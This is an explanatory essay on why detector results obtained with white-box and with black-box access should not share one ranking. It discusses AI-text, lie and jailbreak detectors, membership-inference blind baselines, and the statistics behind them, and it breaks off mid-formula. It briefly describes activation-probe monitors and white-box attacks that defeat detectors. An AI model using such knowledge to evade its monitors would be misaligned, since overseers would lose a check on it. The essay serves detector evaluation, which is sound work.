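# Comparing AI detectors that have different access to the model: why white-box and black-box results do not belong in one ranking

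## What do black-box and white-box mean for a detector?

AI detectors are procedures for flagging items that someone wants to catch. Some flag text written by a language model, a system like the one behind ChatGPT that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Others flag false statements from a model, jailbreaks (prompts written to make a chatbot do what its developer trained it to refuse), or images altered to fool a classifier.

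A paper that introduces a new detector usually includes a table ranking it against older ones, but the detectors in the table do not always use the same information. One may use the probabilities of the model that wrote the text, while another uses only the text. Researchers call the first kind "white-box" and the second "black-box", but their definitions vary, so the same detector can be white-box in one paper and black-box in another.

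### A score and a threshold

A teacher who suspects that a chatbot wrote an essay runs it through a detector. The detector gives the essay a score and flags it if the score passes a threshold. The algorithm in *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) ends with this comparison, classifying a text as probably written by a model if its score is above the threshold and probably not otherwise.

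A teacher checking an essay has little besides the text. *A Survey on Detection of LLMs-Generated Content* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) notes that teachers often do not know which AI service a student used, and rates this as the hardest case. *The Science of Detecting LLM-Generated Texts* (Tang, Chuang and Hu, 2023) describes how an instructor at Texas A&M University, who had no detector, pasted students' assignments into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. This method gives an answer without a score, so there is no threshold to adjust and no error rate to report.

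A company that screens prompts to its own chatbot for jailbreaks is better placed, because it controls the model and can give the detector both the prompt and whatever the model computes while processing it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of such guardrails, covers classifiers that use only the text as well as systems such as JBShield, which compare the model's internal features on the new prompt with its features on jailbreak prompts.

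The source model is the language model that wrote the text being examined. The target model is the model being attacked or monitored, such as the company's chatbot. A surrogate model is one that the detector uses in place of a source model it cannot access, and the teacher's detector almost always needs one.

### AUROC, and the catch rate at a fixed false-alarm rate

Most comparisons of detectors use two metrics. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive item, such as an AI-written essay, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. TPR at fixed FPR is the share of positive items the detector catches (the true positive rate) when its threshold is set to allow a stated false positive rate, which is the share of negative items it flags by mistake.

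Ten invented essays and two invented detectors show how each comes out.

| Essay | Writer | Score from detector A | Score from detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| 2 | AI | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| 3 | Human | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| 4 | AI | 7.2 | 8.1 |
| 5 | AI | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| 6 | Human | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| 7 | AI | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| 8 | Human | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| 9 | Human | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| 10 | Human | 1.0 | 1.5 |

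Five AI essays and five human essays make 25 pairs. For detector A, essays 1 and 2 outscore all five human essays, essays 4 and 5 outscore four each, and essay 7 outscores three. That gives 5 + 5 + 4 + 4 + 3 = 21 pairs, so the AUROC is 21/25 = 0.84. For detector B, four AI essays outscore all five human essays and essay 7 outscores only essay 10, which also gives 21 pairs and an AUROC of 0.84.

Suppose the teacher will accept no false accusations. Detector A's threshold must then be above 7.8, the score of essay 3, so it catches two of the five AI essays (40% TPR at 0% FPR). Detector B's threshold can be just above 5.5, so it catches four (80% TPR). If the teacher tolerates one false accusation for every five human essays (20% FPR), detector A's threshold can drop to just above 4.1, and it also catches four.

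So two detectors with equal AUROCs can still differ twofold where the user most cares, which is why Yang and colleagues recommend reading the two figures together. They note that researchers commonly report TPR at 1% FPR, and that one group used a rate as low as one false alarm in a million. Measuring performance at such strict rates requires many harmless examples. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports that its detector caught 87% of ChatGPT's texts at 1% FPR, but with 150 human texts per dataset, that rate allows only one false alarm.

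### Where text-detection papers draw the line

At each position in a text, a language model gives a probability to every token (word or word fragment) that could come next. Adding up the logarithms of the probabilities of the tokens that actually occur gives the log-probability of the whole text:

log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_N | x₁, …, x_{N−1})

DetectGPT compares log p(x), the log probability that the source model assigns to a passage, with the same value for lightly reworded copies. Mitchell and colleagues call their setting white-box because the detector can get log p(x) from the source model, though they add that it doesn't need the model's architecture or weights (the numerical parameters set by training). A paid programming interface, or API, was enough if it returned probabilities. In 2023, GPT-3's API did, but ChatGPT's did not.

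Even this requirement varies between detectors. Several older detectors use the rank of each token or the entropy of the model's prediction, which require the probabilities of all possible tokens. The APIs for GPT-3 and AI21 Labs' Jurassic-2 did not supply these, so Mitchell and colleagues had to leave those baselines out when they tested these two models, the largest in their study.

In *Fast-DetectGPT*, Bao and colleagues call a setting white-box if the detector scores a passage with the model that may have written it, and black-box if it uses surrogate models instead. *When Less is More* (2026) still follows this rule, defining the white-box setting as the case in which the surrogate model is the source model. Under this definition, the label depends on both the detector and the text, so an average over several source models can mix white-box and black-box results. The black-box averages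 in *Fast-DetectGPT* do this, because they use the open model GPT-Neo-2.7B to score text from five models, including GPT-Neo-2.7B itself. For that model's text, DetectGPT's figure is 0.9797 in both the white-box and black-box parts of the table because the two runs are the same. Excluding that text lowers DetectGPT's black-box average from 0.874 to about 0.847.

The survey by Yang and colleagues also defines the terms by access to the source model, but it distinguishes four levels: full weights, partial outputs such as the top five token probabilities, only the model's name, and no knowledge of the model. It counts the first two as white-box and the last two as black-box. This is not quite consistent with an earlier passage, which puts a model with a known name but unknown parameters in neither category.

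In *Glimpse* (2024), a year after *Fast-DetectGPT*, Bao, Zhao and colleagues redefined the terms by access to the scoring model, whether or not that model wrote the text. Full access makes a method white-box, and API-level access makes it black-box. They drew the distinction this way because *Glimpse* estimates the full list of token probabilities from the few that a commercial API returns, so they needed to separate methods that require the full list from those that don't. Fast-DetectGPT with an open surrogate, which was black-box under their first definition, becomes white-box under the second, while DetectGPT, which can work with an API, becomes black-box. Bao and colleagues note that their usage differs from that of the Yang survey and call it similar to that of Tang and colleagues. But Tang and colleagues define white-box detection as having full access to the language model that produces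 the text, including control over how it writes, which lets a developer plant a watermark.

"API-level access" can mean different things. Wang, Mansurov and colleagues (2023), in *M4*, a large multilingual collection of human and machine text, define black-box detectors as those that need only API-level access, by which they mean having only the generated text. They classify methods that rely on log-probabilities, including DetectGPT, as white-box, even though an API can supply what DetectGPT needs.

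*The Impact of Prompts on Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Text* (Taguchi, Gu and Sakurai, 2024) calls detection white-box when the detector has the prompt, the instruction the user gave the model, and black-box when it does not. Llama 2 7B Chat wrote the test summaries and the much older GPT-2 XL did most of the scoring, so by Mitchell's definition both settings lack the source model. DetectGPT's AUROC was 0.453 without the prompt and 1.000 with it. Part of that gain may come from the test procedure, which added the prompt to the AI-written texts but not to the human ones.

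*Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (Wang, Rushing and colleagues, 2026) uses the strictest current definition of black-box, in which the detector has the candidate text but not the source model's identity, its parameters or the user's prompt. The paper calls surrogates "evaluator models".

The table applies the main definitions to two set-ups. In the first, DetectGPT scores GPT-3's text with GPT-3's own probabilities, obtained through the API. In the second, Fast-DetectGPT scores ChatGPT's text with open models that stand in for ChatGPT. The papers state some of the labels themselves, and the rest follow from their definitions.

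| Definition | What decides the label | DetectGPT with GPT-3's probabilities | Fast-DetectGPT with open surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues, *DetectGPT* | Log-probabilities from the source model | White-box | Black-box |
| Bao and colleagues, *Fast-DetectGPT* | Access to the source model | White-box | Black-box |
| Yang and colleagues | Output probabilities of the source model | White-box, partial | Black-box |
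| Bao and colleagues, *Glimpse* | Full access to the scoring model | Black-box | White-box |
| Wang and colleagues, *M4* | Anything beyond the suspected model's text | White-box | Black-box |
| Taguchi and colleagues | The user's prompt | Black-box unless the prompt is given | Black-box unless the prompt is given |

### Detectors of lies and jailbreaks

The terms are used more consistently for detectors that monitor a model as it runs. For these detectors, white-box means reading the model's internals, chiefly its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. *Telling FIBS* (2026) applies the term to probes, which are small classifiers trained on activations, and contrasts them with black-box monitors, which depend heavily on the model's written chain of reasoning and cost far more to run. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory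 Kinetics* (2026) lists hidden representations, gradients (which measure how the output would shift under small changes) and token distributions as signals that require white-box access, and contrasts them with methods that analyse only the prompt and the response.

People who audit AI systems use a similar scale. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as querying a system and observing its outputs, and white-box access as access to its weights, activations and gradients. It adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. It concludes that auditors must disclose their access so that others can interpret their findings, and the same applies to people who report detector results.

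A broad definition is the most useful for comparing detectors. A detector is white-box if it uses the source or target model's probabilities, activations, gradients or weights, and black-box if it uses none of these. By this definition, Fast-DetectGPT with an open surrogate is black-box when it examines ChatGPT's text, however much access its user has to the surrogate.

### The attacker's access

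In research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier err, "white-box" usually describes what the attacker knows. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, distinguish three adversaries. A zero-knowledge adversary does not know that a detector is in place. A limited-knowledge adversary knows the type of detector and how it was trained, but does not have the trained detector. A perfect-knowledge adversary also has the detector's parameters and can design an input to fool both the classifier and the detector, which is the white-box attack. Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten detection methods they examined by building attacks against each.

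Detection generally gets easier when the detector has more information and harder when the attacker does. A "white-box AUROC of 0.90" could therefore overstate how good a detector is, if it had unusual access to the target model, or be a good result against an attacker who knew all the detector's parameters. Both kinds of access can also occur together, as when an attacker optimises prompts against a detector that reads the target model's activations.

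Papers also use different names for intermediate access. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) calls a jailbreak attack white-box when the attacker has the target model's parameters, black-box when the attacker can only send queries and read replies, and gray-box when the attacker can also obtain token log-probabilities. DetectGPT, however, is called white-box because it uses those log-probabilities.

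### Kinds of privileged access

"Black-box" and "white-box" each cover many situations, so it helps to name the information each detector has. Privileged access is information that one detector in a comparison has and another lacks, and it need not concern the model's internals. For example, a jailbreak detector may have trained on examples of the attacks in the test. The comparison table in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* has a column for detectors that need no jailbreak data in training. One detector may also run a much stronger model than the others, as *Glimpse* does when it scores text with GPT-3.5 where earlier work used a small open model. Calibration data, the harmless examples used to set the threshold, matter only for metrics that depend on a threshold, which AUROC does not.

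Privileged access is sometimes realistic. The chatbot company has its own model's activations, though the teacher will never have the source model's. A test setting is idealised when it grants access that the detector's intended user would not have.

| Kind of access | What it supplies |
|---|---|
| Source model | The probabilities that the writing model itself gave to each token, in place of a surrogate's approximation |
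| Internals | Activations, gradients or weights of the target model, which can carry signals absent from its output |
| Attack examples | Samples made by the same methods as the test attacks, from which a detector can learn their characteristic marks |
| Hidden prompt | The instruction behind the text, which allows scoring in the context where the model wrote it |
| Calibration data | Harmless items like those in the test, which put the threshold close to the intended false-alarm rate |
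| Stronger helper models | A larger or newer model than rival detectors use to score, rewrite or judge the item |

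## Why does unequal access spoil a ranking, and when does it not?

A table of detectors looks like a ranking of methods. A detector's score, though, depends both on its method, the procedure that turns information into a number, and on the information the method receives. Write S(m, i) for the AUROC that method m reaches with information i. One row of a table might hold a text-only classifier, S(m₁, text), and the next a detector that combines the text with the target model's activations, S(m₂, text + activations). The gap between the rows is the sum of two differences:

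S(m₂, text + activations) − S(m₁, text)
= [S(m₂, text + activations) − S(m₂, text)] + [S(m₂, text) − S(m₁, text)]

The first bracket is the access gain, the change in one detector's score when only its access changes. The second compares the two methods with the same access. The table shows only the sum of the two, so a lead of 0.10 could come from an access gain of 0.15 and a method that is worse by 0.05.

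Separating them requires measuring S(m₂, text), which is sometimes impossible. DetectGPT can run on a surrogate when the source model is unavailable, but a probe has no input without activations.

A second way to split the gap is through S(m₁, text + activations). A text-only classifier ignores activations, so its score stays the same when it gets them, and this split attributes the whole gap to the difference between methods. Both splits are arithmetically correct. They disagree because reading activations is part of the method and also requires access, so the share of the lead due to access is undefined until we specify which method to hold fixed.

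DetectGPT's score rose to perfect when it was given the user's prompt, which suggests that access can have a very large effect on scores, even if the test procedure accounts for some of the rise. Few differences between methods are that large.

### Confounding, infeasibility and leakage

People who object to mixed tables may have any of three complaints in mind, and each calls for a different repair.

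The problem just described is confounding. The rows differ in both method and access, so nobody can attribute the gap to either one. This limits what the table proves, but more runs can fix it by testing each detector at every level of access it can use.

A detector is infeasible if its intended users can't run it. Suppose every detector in a table scores GPT-3's text with GPT-3's own probabilities. The comparison of methods is sound because the access is equal, but a teacher who doesn't know which model a student used can't run any of these detectors as tested. The teacher needs a test under their own conditions, or a plain statement of who could use the result, rather than more runs on the same set-up.

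Leakage occurs when a detector's training data overlaps with the test items or closely resembles them. A jailbreak classifier that reads only the prompt has no access to the model's internals, but its developers may have trained it on prompts from the same attack methods used in the test. Its score then measures how well it recognises familiar kinds of attack. If every detector in the table had the same training examples, the ranking may still be fair, but all the scores will be too high for a user who faces new attacks. Testing on a family of attacks excluded from training corrects this and shows how much of the original score depended on familiarity.

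The complaints can apply separately. If a company compares a probe with a text filter on its own chatbot, the difference in access confounds the comparison of methods, but the company can use both detectors, and it is possible that neither has seen the test attacks.

### The best detector never loses by knowing more

The theory of hypothesis testing explains why extra access tilts a comparison in favor of the detector that has it. *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Neyman and Pearson, 1933) shows how best to decide between two fully specified possibilities, such as "a human wrote this text" and "this model wrote it". The decision uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the text under the second possibility divided by its probability under the first. A detector that flags the texts with the highest ratios catches the largest share of model-written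 texts that any detector can catch at the same false-alarm rate. This is because flagging texts with a ratio of 10 adds ten times as much detection per unit of false alarm as flagging texts with a ratio of 1, so a detector with a fixed limit on false alarms does best by flagging the highest ratios first.

Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks*, applied this lemma to AI-written text. The optimal score for a text x is

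Λ(x) = P_M(x) / P_Q(x)

where P_M(x) is the probability that the source model assigns to the text and P_Q(x) is its probability among all human writing. The numerator is what a white-box text detector can compute. Nobody has the denominator, and Koike and colleagues show that many existing detectors amount to different ways of estimating it. Binoculars, a detector that uses a pair of language models, brings in the second model as a reference, while DetectGPT uses its reworded copies. A black-box detector has to estimate the numerator as well, with a surrogate. So the white-box detector works with one unknown quantity and the black-box detector with two.

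The same theorem limits the accuracy of every detector, however much access it has to the model. On an even mix of human and AI texts, the improvement over random guessing cannot exceed √(D/8), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the model's distribution of text differs from the human one. If D is 0.08, the limit is 0.10, so no detector can exceed 60% accuracy.

A small invented example shows how much knowing the source model helps a detector. Suppose essays open with one of three phrases and two language models are in use.

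| Opening phrase | Human writers | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 80% | 10% |
| B | 20% | 10% | 80% |
| C | 60% | 10% | 10% |

If the tester knows that any AI-written essay would come from Model 1, the best detector flags phrase A. It catches 80% of the model's essays at a false-alarm rate of 20%. If the tester knows only that an AI-written essay is equally likely to come from either model, the detector has to use the average of their columns: 45% for A, 45% for B and 10% for C. At the same false-alarm rate, it can flag only A or only B, and it catches 45% of the AI-written essays. Flagging both phrases catches 90% but falsely accuses 40% of the human writers. Both detectors examine the same essay, and each makes the best possible use of the information available.

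Neyman and Pearson's lemma identifies the best detector for given information. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, developed a way to compare one body of information with another, building on work by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. He uses "experiment" to mean whatever someone observes before making a decision. One experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, someone using the first can attain every pattern of expected losses that is attainable with the second.

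*Notes on Blackwell Dominance* (Börgers, 2023) gives the best-known equivalent condition. The richer experiment is more informative exactly when someone could produce the poorer one from it by "garbling", which means randomly scrambling each observation in a way that does not depend on the truth. Deleting part of the observation is a garbling. A detector that has the text and the activations can delete the activations and do whatever the text-only detector does, so it can achieve every combination of error rates that the text-only detector can.

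A detector chooses between two hypotheses. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, notes that in this case the various ways of comparing experiments agree, and that errors of the first and second kinds (false alarms and misses) are enough to express them. The ROC curve plots the best achievable TPR against the FPR across all thresholds. More information can raise this curve but never lower it, so the best achievable AUROC, which is the area under the curve, cannot fall either. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) uses the converse: if one experiment's ROC curve is nowhere below another's, the second experiment is a garbling of the first.

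A higher AUROC alone does not establish this, because ROC curves can cross. In the ten-essay example, detectors A and B had equal AUROCs and B did better at 0% FPR, but at 40% FPR A caught all the AI essays and B caught only 80%. Blackwell's order is also partial. Text plus activations ranks above text alone, but text alone and activations alone may have no order, since neither contains the other.

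Blackwell proved that if one experiment ranks above another, adding the same independent evidence to both preserves their order. It follows that several independent items from the higher-ranked experiment are at least as informative as the same number from the lower-ranked one. A detector therefore cannot lose an advantage in access merely because all the detectors examine more text.

This argument concerns the best possible detector for each body of information. Börgers's definition compares all the results that each experiment makes possible under any decision rule. A published detector uses one fixed rule and can perform worse when given more information. It may weight a useless signal heavily, or its developers may have had too few examples to learn which of several thousand activations matter.

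### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to flag false statements from its own chatbot. A text signal averages 0 for true statements and 1.0 for false ones, with a Gaussian distribution and a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The separation d is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, so the text signal has a separation of 1.0. An internal signal, taken from the activations, has a separation of 1.5. Assume for now that the two signals are independent within each group.

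The difference between a randomly chosen false statement's signal and a randomly chosen true one's has mean d and standard deviation √2. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, so

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For the text signal this gives Φ(0.707) = 0.760. Because a higher value of the text signal always means a higher likelihood ratio, no detector that has only this signal can do better.

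With both signals, the likelihood ratio rises with the weighted sum 1.0 × text + 1.5 × internal, where each weight is that signal's separation. The sum has a separation of √(1.0² + 1.5²) = 1.803, which gives an AUROC of Φ(1.275) = 0.899.

A white-box method that reads the activations but ignores the text would have a separation of 1.5 and an AUROC of 0.856. It would score well above the best possible black-box method, even though it discards a useful signal.

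For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold must be 2.326 standard deviations above the average score for true statements, and the share of false statements above it is Φ(d − 2.326).

| Detector | Separation | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible with the text signal | 1.00 | 0.760 | 0.09 |
| White-box method that ignores the text | 1.50 | 0.856 | 0.20 |
| Best possible with both signals | 1.80 | 0.899 | 0.30 |
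| Text plus an irrelevant internal signal, equal weights | 0.71 | 0.691 | 0.05 |

The wasteful method's AUROC is 0.096 higher than the black-box method's. The extra information was worth 0.139, but the method lost 0.043 of that. The loss looks minor in AUROC, but at the strict threshold the wasteful method flags about a third fewer false statements than the best combination. Out of 1,000 false statements, it flags about 204, compared with about 300 for the best combination and about 92 for the optimal black-box method. The white-box method would have to lose 45% of the available separation before the black-box method matched it.

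The bottom row shows a fixed method that performs worse with more access. The internal signal in this case carries no information about truth, so the best detector would give it zero weight, but this method weights it equally with the text signal. The added noise lowers the AUROC from 0.760 to 0.691.

Independence is a convenient assumption but often a poor one, because a model computes its activations from the text. If the two signals instead have a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the best combination reaches only 0.860, hardly more than the internal signal alone. At a correlation of two-thirds, the text adds nothing, because the text signal is then equivalent to the internal signal shrunk by a third with random noise added, which is a garbling in Blackwell's sense. Both methods are then optimal for what they receive, and the whole gap of 0.096 comes from the difference in information.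 The two rows in the table look the same in either case, so a reader who has only the scores cannot tell whether the winning method wastes information or makes the best use of it.

The theory of benchmark contamination audits in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) similarly separates a method from the information available to it. A benchmark is contaminated when a model was trained on its test questions. The paper uses ρ for the strength of the difference between a model's behaviour on seen and unseen questions, which depends partly on the auditor's access. A score's "efficacy" is the gap between its averages for seen and unseen questions, divided by its standard deviation on unseen ones. Efficacy cannot exceed ρ, so efficacy divided by ρ is the fraction of the available information that the score uses. An auditor can estimate efficacy from control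 questions, but the data give only a lower bound on ρ. A weak result may therefore mean that the score is poor or that the auditor's access provides little information.

### When the detector with less access wins

Unequal access favors the detector with more access, so a comparison is still valid when the detector with less access wins. If a text-only detector outscores a detector with activations on the same statements, its lead cannot come from access. Anyone who has the activations also has the text and could run the text-only detector, so the result holds for users at both levels of access. In the worked example, a white-box method that scored below 0.760 would be using less than 55% of the separation available to it.

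This conclusion is only about the methods. The activations may still be useful, since a better method might combine them with the text and beat both detectors. The argument also doesn't work in reverse, because when the detector with more access wins, its lead may be due to its method, its access or both.

The inference also requires that both detectors examine the same items and that the lead be larger than chance would produce on a test of that size. Most importantly, the winner must have had no information that the loser lacked. The label "black-box" doesn't guarantee this, because it describes only a detector's access to the source model. If *Glimpse*, which uses GPT-3.5 for scoring, beats a detector that has the source model's probabilities but no such helper, each had something the other lacked. A text classifier trained on the attacks used in the test also has information that a white-box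 detector may lack.

### When the user really has the access

A single ranking is legitimate for the chatbot company, which has its model's activations and can use any detector in a mixed table. If the probe catches 20% of false statements at 1% FPR and the text classifier catches 9% at the same rate, the company should prefer the probe. Unlike a researcher comparing methods, the company doesn't need to know whether the lead comes from the method or from the extra information, because it gets both.

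Such a ranking holds only for that user. A firm that rents the same chatbot through an API that returns only text cannot use the detectors that need activations, and the best remaining detector may have ranked low in the full table. Cost also matters, and the detector that needs less access can be more expensive, as with monitors that read a model's chain of reasoning.

Leakage is still a problem for a company that owns the model. Access to the activations doesn't tell the company how a detector will perform on future attacks, so a ranking that favors detectors fitted to known attacks can mislead it as easily as anyone else.

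A provider can also combine two signals, an option that a ranking of separate detectors leaves out. In the worked example, the signals score 0.760 and 0.856 separately and 0.899 together. If the correlation between them were two-thirds, the combination would do no better than the stronger signal alone. The ranking would be the same in both cases, so the provider has to test the combination on its own data.

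### Blind baselines

A detector with very little access can also be used to check the test set itself. The clearest examples come from membership inference attacks, which try to tell whether a given text was in a model's training data. Texts that were are called members, and the "attacker" is whoever runs the detector. Researchers and rights-holders use these attacks to look for copyrighted material, and auditors use them to check for contaminated benchmarks. Koike and colleagues prove that, for an idealised model that fits its training data perfectly, the optimal score for detecting membership is the same ratio P_M(x)/P_Q(x) as for detecting AI-written text, so the two kinds of detector are closely related.

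A blind baseline is a classifier that tries to separate members from non-members without querying the model. In a sound test it should do no better than chance, an AUROC of 0.5, because the only systematic difference between the two groups should be whether the model was trained on them. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, built blind classifiers for eight published test sets and beat the best published attack on every one.

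| Test set | Metric | Best published attack | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUROC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUROC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUROC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |
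| Gutenberg (books) | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |

WikiMIA takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. Das and colleagues deliberately used simple methods. They first extracted the dates in each passage and guessed "member" if the latest was before 2023. This rule caught 52.3% of members at a 5% false positive rate, more than the best attack did. A bag-of-words classifier, based only on which words occur, raised the figure to 94.7%. For the papers from all earlier months, they read the years in the citations and guessed "member" if a paper cited nothing from 2022 or later.

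Subtler differences remained even when the two groups had been matched. LAION-MI draws its non-member captions from a multilingual collection, translated into English and filtered to a subset that was hard to tell from the members on average. But the translation program never produced certain characters, such as the non-breaking space, so a caption that contained one was almost certainly a member. In the Gutenberg set, both groups of books came from the same period, 1850 to 1910. But between the two collection dates, the website had changed the preface it adds to each book, including a link that ended in ".htm" in older files and ".html" in newer ones.

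The one-sided inference does not apply here, and bag-of-words classifiers are not simply better attacks, because most of them had privileged access of their own. Das and colleagues trained the word-based classifiers on labelled members and non-members from the same test set, typically 80% of it, and scored them on the rest. An attacker in the field would not have those labels. The Gutenberg set and the arXiv set with all earlier papers were not public, so Das and colleagues built similar collections, and those comparisons do not use the same items. Three of the eight leads are smaller than one percentage point, too small to establish an order.

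The case against the test sets rests only on how far the blind classifiers scored above chance. When Das and colleagues split BookMIA so that no author appeared in both the training and test portions, the blind AUROC dropped to 0.803. That is lower than the published attack's 0.880 on the original set, but well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. When they removed the formatting clues from the Gutenberg books, the blind classifier still identified 16.6% of members at a 1% false positive rate, where guessing would identify 1%.

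Because the text alone reveals so much, a high score for an attack could come from the model, from the dates and wording, or from both. These test sets therefore cannot show whether the attacks extract anything from the model. Das and colleagues recommend discarding the sets and using models whose developers divided the data at random before training. One source of such data is the Pile, a public training collection with an official test portion. Where a random split is impossible, they recommend comparing every attack with a strong blind baseline.

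A text-only classifier is expected to score 0.5 only in membership inference. When the task is detecting AI-written text, the wording is legitimate evidence, so a text-only classifier that beats chance is no cause for suspicion. A baseline is suspicious there if it succeeds by using something incidental, such as length or file formatting.

This problem still occurs despite the earlier warning. Shihab and colleagues made a text-only classifier a required check in their contamination audits, and six of their own set-ups failed it. Each set-up paired one of three open models with news or Wikipedia text, using 1,600 members and 1,600 non-members. The classifier reached an AUROC between 0.953 and 0.958 in all six, far above their limit of 0.75 for groups from different sources, because the members and non-members came from different collections.

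The detectors' own results would not have revealed this. In the same six set-ups, calibration data predicted the audit's detection rates on new items well, with R² (the share of variation the predictions explain) between 0.83 and 0.98. The audit was reliably detecting something, but the text-only result showed that it could have been detecting the difference between the two collections.

Shihab and colleagues then took one collection at a time, randomly split 1,400 items into two halves and continued training the models on one half. The text-only AUROC fell to between 0.478 and 0.544. Four of the six new set-ups passed all the checks. The other two passed the text-only check but raised false alarms on clean data 28.5% and 57.2% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. One set-up passed with an estimate of 0.544 because any estimate up to 0.55 counted as a pass, even though its 95% interval,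 0.512 to 0.579, excluded chance (0.5).

As a complementary check, they also ran the detector on a model that never received the extra training. They trained a small model, Pythia-160m, on four copies each of 200 reading-comprehension questions, and trained an otherwise identical model without them. With exact copies, the gap between trained and untrained questions was 1.01 larger in the first model than in the second, on a standardised scale averaged over five runs. When the first model was trained only on the answers, the detector still appeared to find a weak signal, with an efficacy of 0.19. The second model produced almost the same signal, with a difference of −0.01 between the two.

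## How does access to the source model reorder detectors of AI-written text?

A zero-shot text detector needs no training on labelled examples. It uses a fixed formula to turn a language model's token probabilities into a score. Those probabilities can come from the source model or, if it isn't available, from a surrogate, so researchers can run the same detector both ways and measure how much access to the source model improves its results. The improvement varies so much between detectors that access can change which one ranks first.

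### Scores from one model

The simplest detector uses the average surprisal of a passage s, which is its log-probability with the sign reversed, divided by the number of tokens L:

I_p(s) = −(1/L) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The detector that papers call "likelihood" or "perplexity" measures a text's surprisal under a model. Text generation favours likely tokens, so a model's own text usually has lower surprisal under that model than human text does. A detector with access computes surprisal with the source model itself. A surrogate assigns somewhat different probabilities to the same tokens, which makes the difference between generated and human text less clear. LogRank, a related detector, uses the logarithm of each token's rank in the model's prediction instead of its probability.

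Another old detector uses entropy, which measures how spread out the model's predictions are:

H(p; s) = −(1/L) Σᵢ Σᵥ p(v | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) log p(v | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The inner sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The entropy at a position depends only on the text before it, so the token that occurs there can affect the entropy only at later positions.

Researchers disagree about whether high or low entropy indicates AI text. Mitchell and colleagues chose high entropy because it fitted their data in most cases. Their entropy baseline had an average AUROC of 0.57 on news and Wikipedia text and 0.38 on stories. *Fast-DetectGPT* used the same convention and reported an AUROC of 0.266 for ChatGPT's text. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the score puts the texts in the wrong order more often than not, so reversing the score's sign would give 0.734. More recent work treats low entropy as the sign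 of AI text, which partly explains why entropy has risen from one of the worst baselines to one of the best.

### Comparing a passage with its alternatives

Surprisal depends on a text's subject as well as its author. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer had a higher perplexity than the average human text because the detector did not have the prompt that made those words likely. Later detectors therefore compare a passage's surprisal with a baseline computed from the same passage.

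DetectGPT gets its baseline from reworded copies. It masks random two-word spans until 15% of the words are hidden, and a separate model, T5, fills the gaps. After about a hundred such copies, it computes

d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃) over the copies x̃

and divides the result by the standard deviation of the copies' log-probabilities. If model p wrote the passage, the passage tends to lie near a local peak of log p, and rewording it usually lowers the probability. For human text, rewording can raise or lower it. Mitchell and colleagues show that d approximates the curvature of log p around the passage. The source model enters the formula twice, because it scores both the original and the copies. A surrogate's peaks may lie elsewhere, so a passage at a peak of the source model may not be at a peak of the surrogate.

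Scoring a hundred copies is slow. Fast-DetectGPT leaves the passage unchanged and considers, at each position, the other tokens that could have appeared there:

d(x) = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

A sampling model q generates the alternatives, and a scoring model p gives their log-probabilities, which have mean μ and standard deviation σ. AI text typically scores around 3 and human text around 0. Since all the alternatives share the same context, the detector doesn't have to process the passage again for each one. In a timing test by Bao and colleagues, it took 233 seconds, while DetectGPT took about 22 hours. The source model usually fills both roles when the detector has access to it. Otherwise, Bao and colleagues' standard choice is GPT-J for sampling and GPT-Neo-2.7B for scoring.

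### Scores from two models

Binoculars also uses two models, usually the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model. Developers train the base version to predict text and then train it further to follow instructions. Call the base version p₁ and the instruction-tuned version p₂. The cross-entropy between them is the average surprisal that p₂ would assign to tokens drawn from p₁:

H(p₁, p₂; s) = −(1/L) Σᵢ Σᵥ p₁(v | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) log p₂(v | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

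Binoculars divides the passage's surprisal by this cross-entropy:

B(s) = I_p₂(s) / H(p₁, p₂; s)

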